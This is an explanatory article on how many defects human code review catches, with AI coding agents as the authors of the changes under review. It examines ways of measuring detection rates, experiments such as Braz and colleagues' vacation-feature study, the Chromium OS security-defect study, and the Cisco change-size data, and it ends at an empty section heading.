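# How well human code review catches defects in AI-generated changes

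## What code review is and how its misses are measured

In code review, developers other than the author read a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. They look for defects and quality problems, and decide whether to accept or discard the change (Davila and Nunes, 2021, *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*). The author may now be a coding agent instead of a person. A coding agent is an AI system that edits code over many steps and submits the result as a change. Software engineers have long asked how many of the problems in a change human reviewers catch, but this is hard to measure.

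Suppose a coding agent writes a discount-code feature for an online shop and opens a pull request (PR), a proposed change submitted for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. The reviewer sees a description and a diff, which shows the lines the change adds, removes or alters compared with the old version. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025, divides the usual process into six steps. Someone creates the change and assigns reviewers, the reviewers comment, the author revises and replies, a reviewer approves, and the author merges.

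Suppose the shop's reviewer leaves two comments. One is that a customer who enters the same code twice gets the discount twice. This is a functional defect, a fault that makes the program behave wrongly. The other is that the agent copied the discount rule into two files, so anyone who edits one copy has to remember to edit the other. This is an evolvability defect, which makes the code harder to understand or change without altering what it does now. The agent fixes both, and the reviewer approves the change. She could also have approved it without commenting, which is called a silent approval. An AI reviewer, a system that reads a change and comments on it, might have commented alongside her.

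She has missed that the shop's refund function, in a file the diff doesn't touch, pays back the list price, so a customer who buys at half price and returns the goods makes a profit. This is a delocalised defect, which is visible only to someone who considers separate parts of the code together. Once merged, it is also an escaped defect. Three weeks later an accountant notices, and a developer writes a follow-up fix, a later change that corrects the fault the earlier one introduced. Her approval was a forecast of the change's outcome, which is whether the discount codes work and do no harm elsewhere.

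### From inspection meetings to pull requests

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a much heavier procedure used at IBM. A good team size was four people: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. After an overview and individual preparation, the team met, and a reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the work aloud until they had covered every piece of logic at least once. The meeting was only for finding errors, and the moderator stopped any attempt to find solutions. Sessions lasted at most two hours because teams tended to find fewer errors after that. The author then reworked the code, and the moderator checked the fixes. If the rework changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all the material again.

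The meeting was the first part of the inspection to be dropped. Fagan thought that preparation turned up far fewer errors than the meeting did, but Tian's *Software Quality Engineering* (2007) lists later findings that preparation exposed most of the defects and the meeting merely consolidated them, which encouraged inspections without meetings. According to Davila and Nunes, agile methods and scattered teams then pushed the practice further in the same direction. Reviewers now read small changes early and often, at times that suit them, through tools such as GitHub and Gerrit and with no fixed rules. Researchers call this modern code review. It takes less effort but leaves a poorer record, because Fagan's moderator logged every error by type and severity, whereas a pull request leaves a thread of comments that mixes defects with questions, remarks on style and thanks.

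Teams also review code to transfer knowledge, share expertise and gradually establish common coding habits, according to Yang and colleagues. Many of the defects reviewers find concern future maintenance. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites earlier work in which most of what reviewers found concerned evolvability. The number of comments, or even of defects found, is therefore a poor guide to how many functional faults reviewers missed.

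### Found, out of how many?

The detection rate is the number of defects that review finds divided by the number present in the change. Fagan called the same fraction, times 100, "error detection efficiency". For the discount codes the rate is two out of three, or 67%, which can be calculated only because the example came with a complete list of faults, something no real project has. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) note in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* that nobody can count the defects in a system before it has been in operation for a while.

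Fagan measured the share of errors that inspections caught by waiting to see how many more were found later. In one insurance program, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, testing before acceptance found 8 more, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none. He divided 38 by the total of 46 and got 82 percent. Such a rate is an upper bound, because the total includes only the errors found so far and any error found later would lower the rate.

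He also suggested estimating how many errors remain from the number found. For example, if inspections usually catch half the errors and this one caught ten, ten remain. This assumes that the catch rate from past projects holds for the current one. A short list of findings may mean that the code is clean or that the reviewer read it carelessly, and the list alone is not enough to tell which.

Researchers have three better ways to get at the missing denominator.

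### Planting defects

In a seeded-defect experiment, researchers plant known defects in code, give it to reviewers and count how many they find. This is the only method that provides both an exact count of the defects to be found and a way to identify what caused a difference in detection. Researchers can identify the cause because every reviewer faces the same defects and can be randomly assigned to a particular tool or file order.

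If planted defects are easier to find than the ones authors actually make, the rate at which reviewers catch them overstates how well review works on real defects. This objection comes from software testing. Briand and colleagues describe 1972 work in which Mills planted defects in programs before testing to estimate how many real defects the programs held. If testers find 10 of 20 planted defects and 15 real ones, they have presumably found half of the real ones too, for a total of 30. Musa and colleagues later objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, the testers found less than half of the real defects, and there are more than 30.

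One remedy is to plant real mistakes. Briand and colleagues used requirements documents, including a 17-page cash machine specification containing 29 defects, in which the experimenters had put back errors from the documents' own history. These defects are realistic, but somebody had already noticed each one, so the count excludes the kind that nobody ever notices. Participants also know that they are in a study, and Fagan already worried about the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to do better when they know they are being observed. Faults from human authors are a fair substitute for faults in agent-written code only if agents make similar ones.

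### Mining later fixes

Researchers can search a project's history for follow-up fixes and trace them back to the changes that people had approved, without staging a review. Rahman and colleagues did this for 182 open-source projects. Suppose a file appears in pull requests 5, 10 and 33. If a commit (a saved step within a pull request) in number 33 touches the file and its message contains "bug", "fix", "fixup", "error", "crash" or "fail", they label the file as it stood in number 10 "latent buggy". They assume that the reviewers of number 10 missed a defect.

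Of 756,814 such file instances, 57% received the label. Either more than half of the files that developers returned to had an escaped defect, or the label also covers a lot of routine maintenance. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a later fix may concern a new requirement or a defect older than the pull request it is counted against. For example, a defect introduced in pull request 5 can be counted against pull request 10. They had two experienced developers check 384 commits by hand, and the developers agreed with the labels more than 96% of the time. This supports using the keyword rule to identify fixes, but it does not show whether the earlier review missed the defect.

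The method also errs in the other direction, because it marks a file as clean if nobody has yet fixed the defect in it. It counts the defects that escaped review but not those reviewers caught, so it measures how often problems appear later rather than a detection rate. Its strength is that it covers far more real changes, made under real deadlines, than any experiment could. It can show which kinds of change developers have to repair more often, but it cannot by itself show why, since the files that need more fixes may simply be the difficult ones. Studies of what happens to merged changes written by AI agents rely on the same sort of evidence and the same assumptions.

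### Capture-recapture

The third method estimates the denominator from the overlap between reviewers. It comes from methods for counting animals. *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies* (Schwarz, 2025) traces the fisheries version to Petersen's work in the 1890s. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later takes a second catch. If a third of the second catch is marked, the lake holds about three times as many fish as the biologist marked. Researchers first applied the idea to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The defects each reviewer reports are treated as a catch, and a defect that two reviewers report counts as a recapture.

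Say reviewer A finds 6 defects in a change, reviewer B finds 5, and 3 are the same. With n₁ and n₂ for the two counts and m for the overlap, the estimate of the total N is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 6 × 5 / 3 = 10.

Reviewer A found 6 defects and reviewer B found 5, with 3 in common, so together they found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 different defects. The formula uses this overlap to estimate the total. A found 3 of B's 5 defects, which suggests that A finds about 60% of all defects. If A's 6 defects are 60% of the total, the total is 10, so about 2 remain. By the same argument, B finds about 50%. Together they found an estimated 80% of the defects.

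With numbers this small, the estimate is fragile. The total would have been 15 with an overlap of 2, and 7.5 with an overlap of 4. With no overlap, the formula breaks down. Schwarz gives Chapman's correction for small samples, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end: 7 × 6 / 4 − 1 = 9.5. For this example, his variance formula and the kind of interval his software computes give a 95% range of about 7 to 14 defects. The bottom of that range is impossible, since the reviewers have already found 8.

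The formula's assumptions are a bigger problem than chance. It assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every defect is equally visible. The second assumption nearly always fails, because some defects are glaring and others are subtle. For example, a change might have 30 defects, 5 of them glaring. Both reviewers find all 5, and each also finds 5 of the 25 subtle ones, with one in common. Now n₁ and n₂ are 10 and the overlap is 6, so the estimate is just under 17. The reviewers have found 14 defects and would conclude that about 3 are left, when 16 are. The glaring defects increase the overlap, which makes the search look nearly complete. The estimate also leaves out any defect that neither reviewer could have seen, and the refund fault might well be one.

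The estimate can be wrong in either direction if the reviewers' findings are not independent. It will be too low if reviewers confer, because they will report more of the same defects, and too high if they specialise, because they will share fewer. For example, if A had looked mainly at security and B at arithmetic, and they had only one finding in common, the same counts would give an estimate of 30. In an ordinary pull request, the second reviewer can read the first one's comments and has little reason to repeat them, which shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimate. Failing to recognise that two differently worded comments describe one defect has the same effect. In the data that Briand and colleagues used, two people had to go through the inspectors' lists and merge the duplicates. Using the method on code review requires collecting each reviewer's findings before the reviewers see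 each other's.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of capture-recapture on documents whose defects they knew. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend the jackknife estimator, a version that allows for some defects being harder to see than others. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) also gives four inspectors as the minimum. Capture-recapture is therefore mostly useful as a warning when only one or two people read a change. If two independent reviewers find few of the same defects, there is good reason to suspect that many remain, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that few do.

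### Odds and odds ratios

Many studies of review report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose one group of reviewers finds 60 of 100 planted defects and another group finds 30. The first group's odds of finding a defect are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The second group's are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing the first group's odds by the second's gives an odds ratio of 3.5, although the first group found only twice as many defects. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and a value below 1 means the event is less likely in the first group.

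Published papers sometimes describe an odds ratio as if it were a ratio of probabilities. Rahman and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.17 for whether a file that later needed a fix had received a review comment, and in one place they describe it as a 17% higher likelihood. If half of the other files received comments, an odds ratio of 1.17 means that about 54% of the files that later needed a fix did, which is 8% higher. The two measures are close only when the event is rare. For example, probabilities of 2% and 1% have a ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02.

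## How many defects reviewers find

Early experiments on detection compared reading a program with running it. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, Myers (1978) had 59 highly experienced professionals look for errors in a small program using seven methods. Inspection was about as effective as the methods that involved a computer. The best results came from pairs who tested the program separately and then pooled their findings. Individual results varied enormously, and some methods were better than others at finding certain types of error.

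Naur wrote the original version of the text-formatting program in 1969, using techniques for proving programs correct. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, reused the program and kept nine of its faults, leaving out some that were open to dispute. They added a plotting routine, a set of list-processing utilities and a program for maintaining a database of references. The four programs had 34 faults in all. At least 19 of these were mistakes the programmers had made during development, which partly answers the worry that planted defects are too easy to find.

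Basili and Selby recruited 42 students and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. Each person worked on three programs and used a different technique on each. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these descriptions into an account of the whole, and compared that account with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, ran the program, and checked the output. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make the program execute every statement.

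On average, the professionals found 16 percentage points more of a program's faults by reading than by testing, with a 95% range of about 10 to 22 points. They also found about 1.5 more faults per hour when reading, by their own estimates of the time they spent. They had mostly used functional testing in their jobs, so practice doesn't explain the result. Among the students, reading did no better than functional testing. The source code had no comments, which Basili and Selby considered the worst case for readers.

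The testers noticed only 70% of the faults that showed up in their own test output. Reading the code was particularly good for finding interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. This is encouraging for catching delocalised defects in review, but these readers had a whole small program in front of them, while a reviewer usually has a diff.

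Basili and Selby also asked the professionals what share of the faults they thought they had found. The code readers' guesses correlated at 0.79 with the share they had actually found, while the functional testers' guesses were unrelated to theirs. Code readers may therefore have some sense of how much they have missed. But the correlation only shows that those who found more tended to guess higher, and all of their guesses could still have been too high.

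### A missing check in a short change

An experiment by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, is much closer to reviewing a pull request. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a Java change online in a tool that displayed it as a diff. The change was for a feature that manages employees' vacations and affected two classes and six methods. The researchers told participants only that they were looking for ways to improve code review, and didn't mention their interest in security.

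Each participant received one of two versions at random. In one, which was 137 lines long, the program inserted an employee ID supplied by the user directly into a database command. Anyone who typed a fragment of a command instead of an ID could change what the database did. This fault, called SQL injection, is one of the best-known security faults. The other version, which was 145 lines long, let employees buy extra vacation days without checking that the number was positive. An employee who entered minus five days would receive money instead of paying it. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug that appeared only in a corner case (an unusual or extreme input).

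Of the 80 people who received the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) who received the unchecked quantity. Braz and colleagues give the second figure as 18% in their text, but the counts in their results come to 21%. They describe their odds ratio of 6.9 as "seven times more likely", which is the misreading discussed in the previous section. The detection rate for the SQL injection was about three times as high.

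Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection now found it. They could recognise it but hadn't been looking for it, and one had been "looking mainly for good programming practices". Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity, only 7 found it even when they knew that something was there. Eight said they had taken the corner-case bug for the vulnerability. In total, 60 people never found the vulnerability in their version.

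Carelessness probably doesn't explain the misses. Braz and colleagues planted the corner-case bug partly to check whether participants were making an effort, and those who found it were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability. The length of the review made no significant difference either. The factors that did matter were the type of vulnerability, how often participants reviewed code, and whether they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

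| Experiment | Reviewers | Material | Defects to find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | 59 professionals | One small program | More than 9 | Inspection did about as well as testing, and pooled pairs of testers did best |
| Basili and Selby | 32 professionals, 42 students | Four uncommented programs | 34 | Professionals found 16 points more by reading than by testing |
| Braz and colleagues | 80 | 137-line change | SQL injection | 65% found it, 81% after a warning |
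| Braz and colleagues | 66 | 145-line change | Unchecked quantity | 21% found it, 32% after a warning |
| Braz and colleagues | All 146 | Either change | Corner-case bug | 52% found it, and nobody else did after the warning |

### Why the rates differ so widely

The two vulnerabilities offer the clearest comparison because the code was nearly the same and reviewers were randomly assigned one version. Both faults came from failing to check input, and a developer could fix either on the same principle. A reviewer can recognise SQL injection from the way the line is written. To find the unchecked quantity, the reviewer has to ask, without any prompt from the code, what would happen if somebody entered a number that no honest user would enter.

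Any overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of defects. Suppose a change has 20 defects, and reviewers find 65% of those with a familiar pattern and 21% of the rest. They will find about 43% of the total if half have a familiar pattern, but about 25% if only two do, even though their skill is the same. Experimenters also affect the rate when they choose which defects to plant. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs for an experiment on AI-written reviews. They avoided bugs that are very easy to detect, such as those that crash the program, because an author is unlikely to submit code in that state. Including such bugs would have raised the detection rate but made the results less informative about review.

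The share of faults found also depends on the program, even when the technique stays the same. Basili and Selby's participants found a larger share of the faults in the plotting routine and the list-processing utilities than in the text formatter and the database program. Reviewers also differ from one another, but years of experience explain little of the difference. Across all 74 of Basili and Selby's participants, professional experience had a correlation of only 0.22 with the number of faults found. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, neither years of Java nor years of professional development made a significant difference.

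Reviewers' instructions also matter. Basili and Selby's readers had a specification and only had to find where the program departed from it, while the reviewers of the vacation feature could comment on whatever they liked. But Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who reviewed web applications specifically for security were still relatively ineffective at finding the vulnerabilities.

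The 52% and 65% rates may not hold for human code review in general. The code in these experiments was also written by people. The rate for coding agents' changes will be lower if agents leave fewer faults with a familiar pattern and more that require a reviewer to imagine a strange input, and higher if the reverse is true.

### What reviewers find in daily practice

In ordinary reviews, nobody knows how many defects the code contains, so researchers have sorted the problems that reviewers reported. According to Tufano and colleagues, Mäntylä and Lassenius found that 77% of these problems were evolvability defects and 23% functional defects.

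The split between evolvability and functional defects covers only the defects reviewers found, so we can't tell from it what share of functional defects they missed. Suppose reviewers report 77 evolvability defects and 23 functional ones. They found half of the functional defects if the changes contained 46, but only a tenth if the changes contained 230.

Functional defects can make up a low share of findings even when reviewers are good at catching them. Authors usually run their code before they submit it, and automated tests often run before review. Both remove functional defects but leave duplicated code and confusing names. Reviewers can also nearly always think of a better name or a tidier structure, so they rarely run out of evolvability findings.

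Counts of security findings don't give a detection rate either, because a low count could mean that vulnerabilities are rare or that reviewers seldom notice them. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) reports 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, in which about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

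Some researchers are nevertheless sceptical of review. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, say that Beller and colleagues, who studied the problems that open-source reviews fix, questioned how well review identifies vulnerabilities. They also cite *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) for the point that developers don't always review effectively and that this slows development. As a claim about detection, that paper's title is too strong, since 52% of the participants in the vacation experiment found the corner-case bug, and no breakdown of review comments could establish it. The title may still be good advice for a manager who relies on review as the main protection against bugs.

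### Security defects that reviewers caught and missed

Paul, Turzo and Bosu compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that let one through. Medical researchers call this design a case-control study and use it, for example, to compare the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. The code came from Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system, where every change must be reviewed.

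To find security defects that reviewers had caught, Paul and colleagues searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for 105 security-related words, such as "overflow", "race" and "exploit", and read the results by hand. They counted a catch only if they agreed that the code looked vulnerable and that its author had acknowledged the problem, either by changing the code or with a reply such as "Oops!". This left 516 reviews. To find defects that reviewers had missed, they took 239 security defects that developers had later fixed, traced the repaired lines back to the changes that introduced them, and found the 374 reviews that had approved those changes.

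The catches make up 58% of the combined 890 reviews, but this is not a detection rate because the two groups come from different searches. The search for catches leaves out reviewers who caught a defect without using any of the 105 words, and defects that nobody has discovered yet can't be counted among the misses. The comparison can only show how the two groups differ.

The caught and missed groups differ greatly in the type of defect. The caught group had all 53 defects that came from using a function known to be dangerous, 95% of the failures to release a resource such as memory, and 89% of the faults in coordinating tasks that run at the same time. It had only 11% of the failures to check input, 12% of the faults in controlling access, and 5% of the cases in which a program used a resource after giving it up. Paul and colleagues noticed that reviewers tended to catch defects they could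 recognise from a few lines of code and to miss those that required running the program or understanding a larger part of it.

The search method probably exaggerates this contrast. The list of security words included the names of several dangerous functions, such as "strcpy", so comments about them were easy to find. A comment such as "what if this is negative?" contained none of the words. The misses, in turn, underrepresent dangerous functions, because one that never causes trouble doesn't lead to a bug report. Still, the vacation experiment showed a similar contrast, and its random assignment rules out this kind of bias. In both cases, reviewers were good at recognising a familiar pattern and poor at noticing a missing check.

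### Nine factors

Paul and colleagues then examined 18 characteristics of each review. They kept only one from each group of heavily overlapping characteristics, which left 12 for their statistical model. Nine of these were significantly related to whether reviewers had caught the defect. Given one review that caught a defect and one that missed a defect, the model would score the first higher about 91% of the time, at least on the data used to build it.

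| Factor | Odds ratio for catching the defect |
|---|---|
| The change is marked as a bug fix | 4.55 |
| Reviewer's share of the file's past reviews | 1.83 |
| Complexity of the file (number of separate paths through the code) | 1.12 |
| Time from the start of the review to its end | 1.01 |
| Earlier reviews between the same author and reviewer | 1.01 |
| Reviewer's total number of past reviews | 0.99 |
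| Comments on the file in the current review | 0.98 |
| Earlier commits to the file | 0.97 |
| Directories that the change touches | 0.76 |

The odds ratios in this table aren't directly comparable, because each is for one unit and the units are very different. The number of directories ran from 1 to 10, while a reviewer's past reviews ran into the hundreds. An odds ratio of 0.99 per review can therefore have a larger total effect than one of 0.76 per directory.

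The number of directories (folders of code) a change touched was the strongest predictor of whether reviewers caught a defect. Suppose reviewers have a 50% chance of catching a defect when a change touches one directory. With an odds ratio of 0.76, the chance falls to about 43% for two directories and, if each further directory has the same effect, to about 30% for four. But changes that touch many directories usually also touch many files and lines. These three measures were so closely related that Paul and colleagues kept only the number of directories, so the 0.76 may reflect the size of a change as much as its spread.

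The tracing method could also inflate this result. When a repair was traced to several earlier changes, Paul and colleagues prioritized those that contributed the most lines, which would tend to put large changes in the missed group. They removed unrelated changes by hand, which reduces the problem but may not eliminate it. The 239 defects were traced to 374 changes, so some were traced to more than one. If a defect arises only when two changes are combined, the earlier change may have contained no defect for its reviewer to find.

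Reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch the defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that experienced reviewers may become tired or hurried, or that finding security defects takes skills that people don't acquire from ordinary reviews. Teams may also send the hardest changes to their most experienced reviewers, who would then miss more defects even if they were better at finding them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Its result also seems to conflict with the vacation experiment, in which frequent reviewers did better, although that experiment measured how often people had reviewed over the past year rather than their career total. A long record of reviewing doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a security defect, but the evidence doesn't establish that experience makes reviewers worse.

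The number of reviewers made no detectable difference in Chromium OS (odds ratio 1.04, well within chance), although a second reviewer should help if the two work independently. If each has a 21% chance of finding the unchecked quantity, the chance that at least one finds it is 38%. One possible reason for the Chromium OS result is that reviewers of the same change can see each other's comments and may each assume that somebody else has looked at the difficult part. The pairs in Myers's experiment worked separately before pooling their findings.

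The largest result in the table is for bug fixes. Paul and colleagues write that reviewers were 4.55 times more likely to catch a vulnerability in a change marked as a bug fix, but this figure is also an odds ratio, so it would raise an even chance to 82%. They think that reviewers are more cautious when they know that the code has already gone wrong once. This would fit the vacation experiment, in which a warning helped many people find the SQL injection. But bug fixes may also be smaller or simpler than other changes in ways that the model doesn't fully account for.

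### Do small experiments underestimate reviewers who know the code?

Unlike the participants in these experiments, a developer may be reviewing code she has worked on for years, written by colleagues whose habits she knows. Braz and colleagues deliberately wrote a change that belonged to no existing project, so that no participant would have the advantage of knowing the code. If familiarity helps, reviewers who know the code would find a larger share of defects than the participants did.

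Other features of the experiments made the task easier. The diff contained everything participants needed to find either vulnerability, whereas the refund fault in the discount-code example was in a file the diff didn't touch. The change was also short, and participants knew researchers would read their comments. A reviewer at work may have a dozen other changes waiting. Some differences between the experiments and ordinary review raised the detection rates and others lowered them, and it isn't obvious which mattered more.

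The Chromium OS data give the objection some support. The odds ratio of 1.83 compares a reviewer who took part in all of a file's past reviews with one who took part in none. If the newcomer has a 50% chance of catching a defect, the reviewer with the full history has a chance of about 65%. Few reviewers have such a complete history with a file, and the gain is smaller for those who don't. The benefit seems to come from knowing the particular file, since having done many reviews overall did not help.

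Chromium OS reviewers also missed failures to check input, even though they were working on their own project and could draw on its history and their colleagues. Of the 81 such failures in the data, 72 passed review. Some of the imbalance between missed and caught failures comes from the search for security words, as explained above, but reviewers missed those 72 regardless.

Broader field evidence suggests that review prevents a good share of defects. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that unreviewed commits are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this would mean that review stops half of the commits that would have introduced a defect. But they probably aren't alike. Developers may skip review for urgent repairs, which are risky and would make the estimate too high, or for trivial edits, which are safe and would make it too low.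 Braz and colleagues also cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects which concluded that code review reduces security bugs, but that finding doesn't provide a detection rate.

Fagan's figure of 82 percent is weak evidence that familiarity with a program would by itself bring an ordinary pull-request review to the same level. His inspectors included the designer and the coder, so they knew the program, and the figure is much higher than any rate in the vacation experiment before the warning. But it is an upper bound, and it came from a much more thorough procedure than an ordinary pull-request review.

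Some of the benefit of familiarity may not carry over to agent-written code. A reviewer can know a file well no matter who or what edits it. But Paul and colleagues think developers who often review each other's work also learn where the other tends to make mistakes, and a reviewer may have to relearn this when her team switches coding agents.

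## Change size and reading speed

In the Chromium OS data, reviewers missed more security defects when a change touched many directories. Developers are often advised to keep changes small, usually with a limit of 200 to 400 lines per review. Atlassian's *code review best practices* gives this limit and credits a study at Cisco. SmartBear, which sells code review software, ran that study and published it in 2006 in the book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* by Cohen, Teleki and Brown.

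### The Cisco study

For ten months, 50 developers working on MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing product, had to review every change before it was merged into the shared code. They used SmartBear's Code Collaborator, which recorded the number of lines, the hours spent and the defects logged. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, summarised the results of 2,500 reviews, totalling 3.2 million lines, in an article for CMCrossroads. The average review was 1,280 lines, more than three times the maximum he recommends, though a few very large reviews could account for this.

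The defect logs weren't reliable enough to use, so SmartBear picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects from the discussions, according to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post that works through the chapter. A defect was any code change that wouldn't have happened without the review, which would include a better variable name.

SmartBear then calculated the defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. The average was 32, and 61% of the reviews found no defects. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius found that three quarters of the defects in the reviews they studied were evolvability defects. If the same share applies to SmartBear's data, only about 8 of the 32 defects per thousand lines were functional.

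Defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines, fell sharply once a review went above 200 lines. Cohen concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Density was above average for reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour, and below average in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour.

SmartBear had a commercial interest in these results and has used the study to promote its tool. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but they leave a lot of room for interpretation because developers chose the size of their changes and reviewers chose how fast to read. Large or hurried reviews may have differed from the others in many ways. The study also had no control group, yet SmartBear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* claims that these lightweight reviews found just as many bugs as formal inspections.

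The same guide says reviewers who keep to the limits will find 70–90% of the defects. The Cisco data can't support this, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Researchers did know in the vacation experiment, where both changes were under 150 lines. Without a warning, only 65% of reviewers found even the SQL injection, so keeping a change under 200 lines doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find 70% of the defects.

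### Fewer defects found, or fewer to find?

Cohen treats density as a measure of how effective a reviewer is. If two people read the same code and one finds more defects, he reasons, that reviewer was more effective. This is right, because both had the same number of defects to find. He then compares reviews of different changes, which works only if large and small changes have equally many defects per line. The relation is

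defects found per 1,000 lines = defects present per 1,000 lines × detection rate.

Suppose a reviewer finds 4 defects in a 100-line change and 20 in a 1,000-line change. The density of defects found has halved, from 40 to 20 per thousand lines. If the small change had 8 defects and the large one had 80, the detection rate has also halved, from 50% to 25%. But if the large change had only 40, the reviewer found 50% of the defects in both changes.

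Large changes could easily have fewer defects per line. A large change may rename a function in fifty files or move code without altering it, which rarely introduces defects, while a small change often repairs code that has already caused problems. Reviewers may also report less of what they notice in a large change. A reviewer with 2,000 lines to read may ignore a clumsy name and comment only on what would break. This lowers the number of defects reported per line without affecting the detection rate for functional defects.

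For large changes, Cohen considered only the explanation that reviewers miss more, but he considered both explanations for another result. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewers beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. The authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have made the reviewers complacent. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had fixed their mistakes, because reviewers often disputed the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code. The blogger remained sceptical and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines.

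Measuring density as defects found per thousand lines also exaggerates the drop. One defect found in a ten-line change gives a density of 100, so the result for a change that small is either zero or very high. A 1,000-line change reaches the same density only if the reviewer finds 100 defects. The highest densities will therefore tend to come from small changes even if size has no effect on reviewers. Including the small reviews with no findings in the average would avoid this problem.

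Two other findings from Cisco are hard to reconcile with a steep drop. According to the blog post, SmartBear saw no clear relation between reading speed and the size of the change, and described the number of defects found per hour as constant. Density equals the defects found per hour divided by the lines read per hour, so if neither depended on size, density wouldn't either. But SmartBear used "constant" loosely. The rate was under 20 defects an hour in 94% of reviews, so it could have varied between 0 and 20 in those reviews.

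People who repeat the rule tend to leave out these doubts. Atlassian says reviewers find most bugs in the first 200 lines, but the Cisco chart compares whole reviews of different sizes, not places within a review. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020) relies on the same drop in density, which doesn't prove that larger pull requests result in more bugs. *Modern Code Review*, a teaching text, calls the numerical limits "rigid". It also cites a study of 212,687 pull requests by Mariotto and colleagues, in which changes of 200 to 400 lines accounted for 66% to 75% of the defects reviewers detected. This share depends on both how many pull requests were that size and how well people reviewed them.

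An experiment with planted defects can separate the two explanations, because the researchers know how many defects each change has. Ideally, they would put the same defects in a short change and a long one and assign reviewers to one or the other at random. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* cites work by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), who found that people review small changes significantly better than longer and more complex ones. This finding supports small changes better than the Cisco chart does, although complexity may explain some of the difference.

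The Chromium OS comparison includes only changes that researchers linked to a security defect, so a shortage of defects can't explain why reviewers did worse on changes that touched many directories. However, the method for tracing missed defects may have been biased towards large changes.

Researchers could estimate the detection rate for ordinary changes by counting both the defects found in review and those found later, as Fagan did. SmartBear counted only the defects found in review, while Rahman and colleagues, whose method the first section described, counted only later fixes.

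### Later fixes in small and large changes

In their September 2026 paper, Rahman and colleagues analysed 330,343 merged pull requests that each changed at least two files. If reviewers miss a larger share of defects in large changes than in small ones, and the changes are otherwise similar, a larger share of the files in large changes should need a follow-up fix.

The latent bug rate, the share of files whose next change was a bug fix, was lowest for pull requests with around ten files (35.1% at exactly ten). It was above 60% for those with two or three files and above 59% for those with more than 20.

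Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones give them too much to read. They don't recommend ten files as an ideal size, and the pattern could have other explanations. Developers often try a small fix first and then follow it with another, which would raise the rate for small changes however well people reviewed them. The dip at ten files is also suspiciously deep. If it reflects a good balance between context and effort, pull requests with nine or eleven files should have rates nearly as low. A dip confined to exactly ten would more likely come from some routine, such as a version update that always changes the same ten files.

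The overall rate was 57% partly because Rahman and colleagues counted a file only if developers changed it again in a later pull request. Judging by the size groups they report, the 330,343 pull requests contained at least 1.7 million changed files, but they counted only 756,814. Excluding more than half of the files could hide a real difference between large and small changes.

Suppose developers change 100 files in small pull requests and later return to 40 of them, 24 to fix a bug. They change another 100 files in large pull requests and later return to 20, 12 to fix a bug. The latent bug rate is 60% in both groups, although twice as many files from the small pull requests needed a fix.

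Even a correct rate wouldn't show that size caused the later fixes. Rahman and colleagues describe their results as associations, because they didn't adjust for how complex a file was or how often developers changed it, both of which help predict faults.

At face value, small changes had many defects found per line at Cisco and many later fixes in the open-source projects, as one would expect if they contained more defects to begin with. But "small" doesn't mean the same thing in the two studies, since a pull request can alter a thousand lines in two files or one line in each of thirty.

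### Thinner comments and later files

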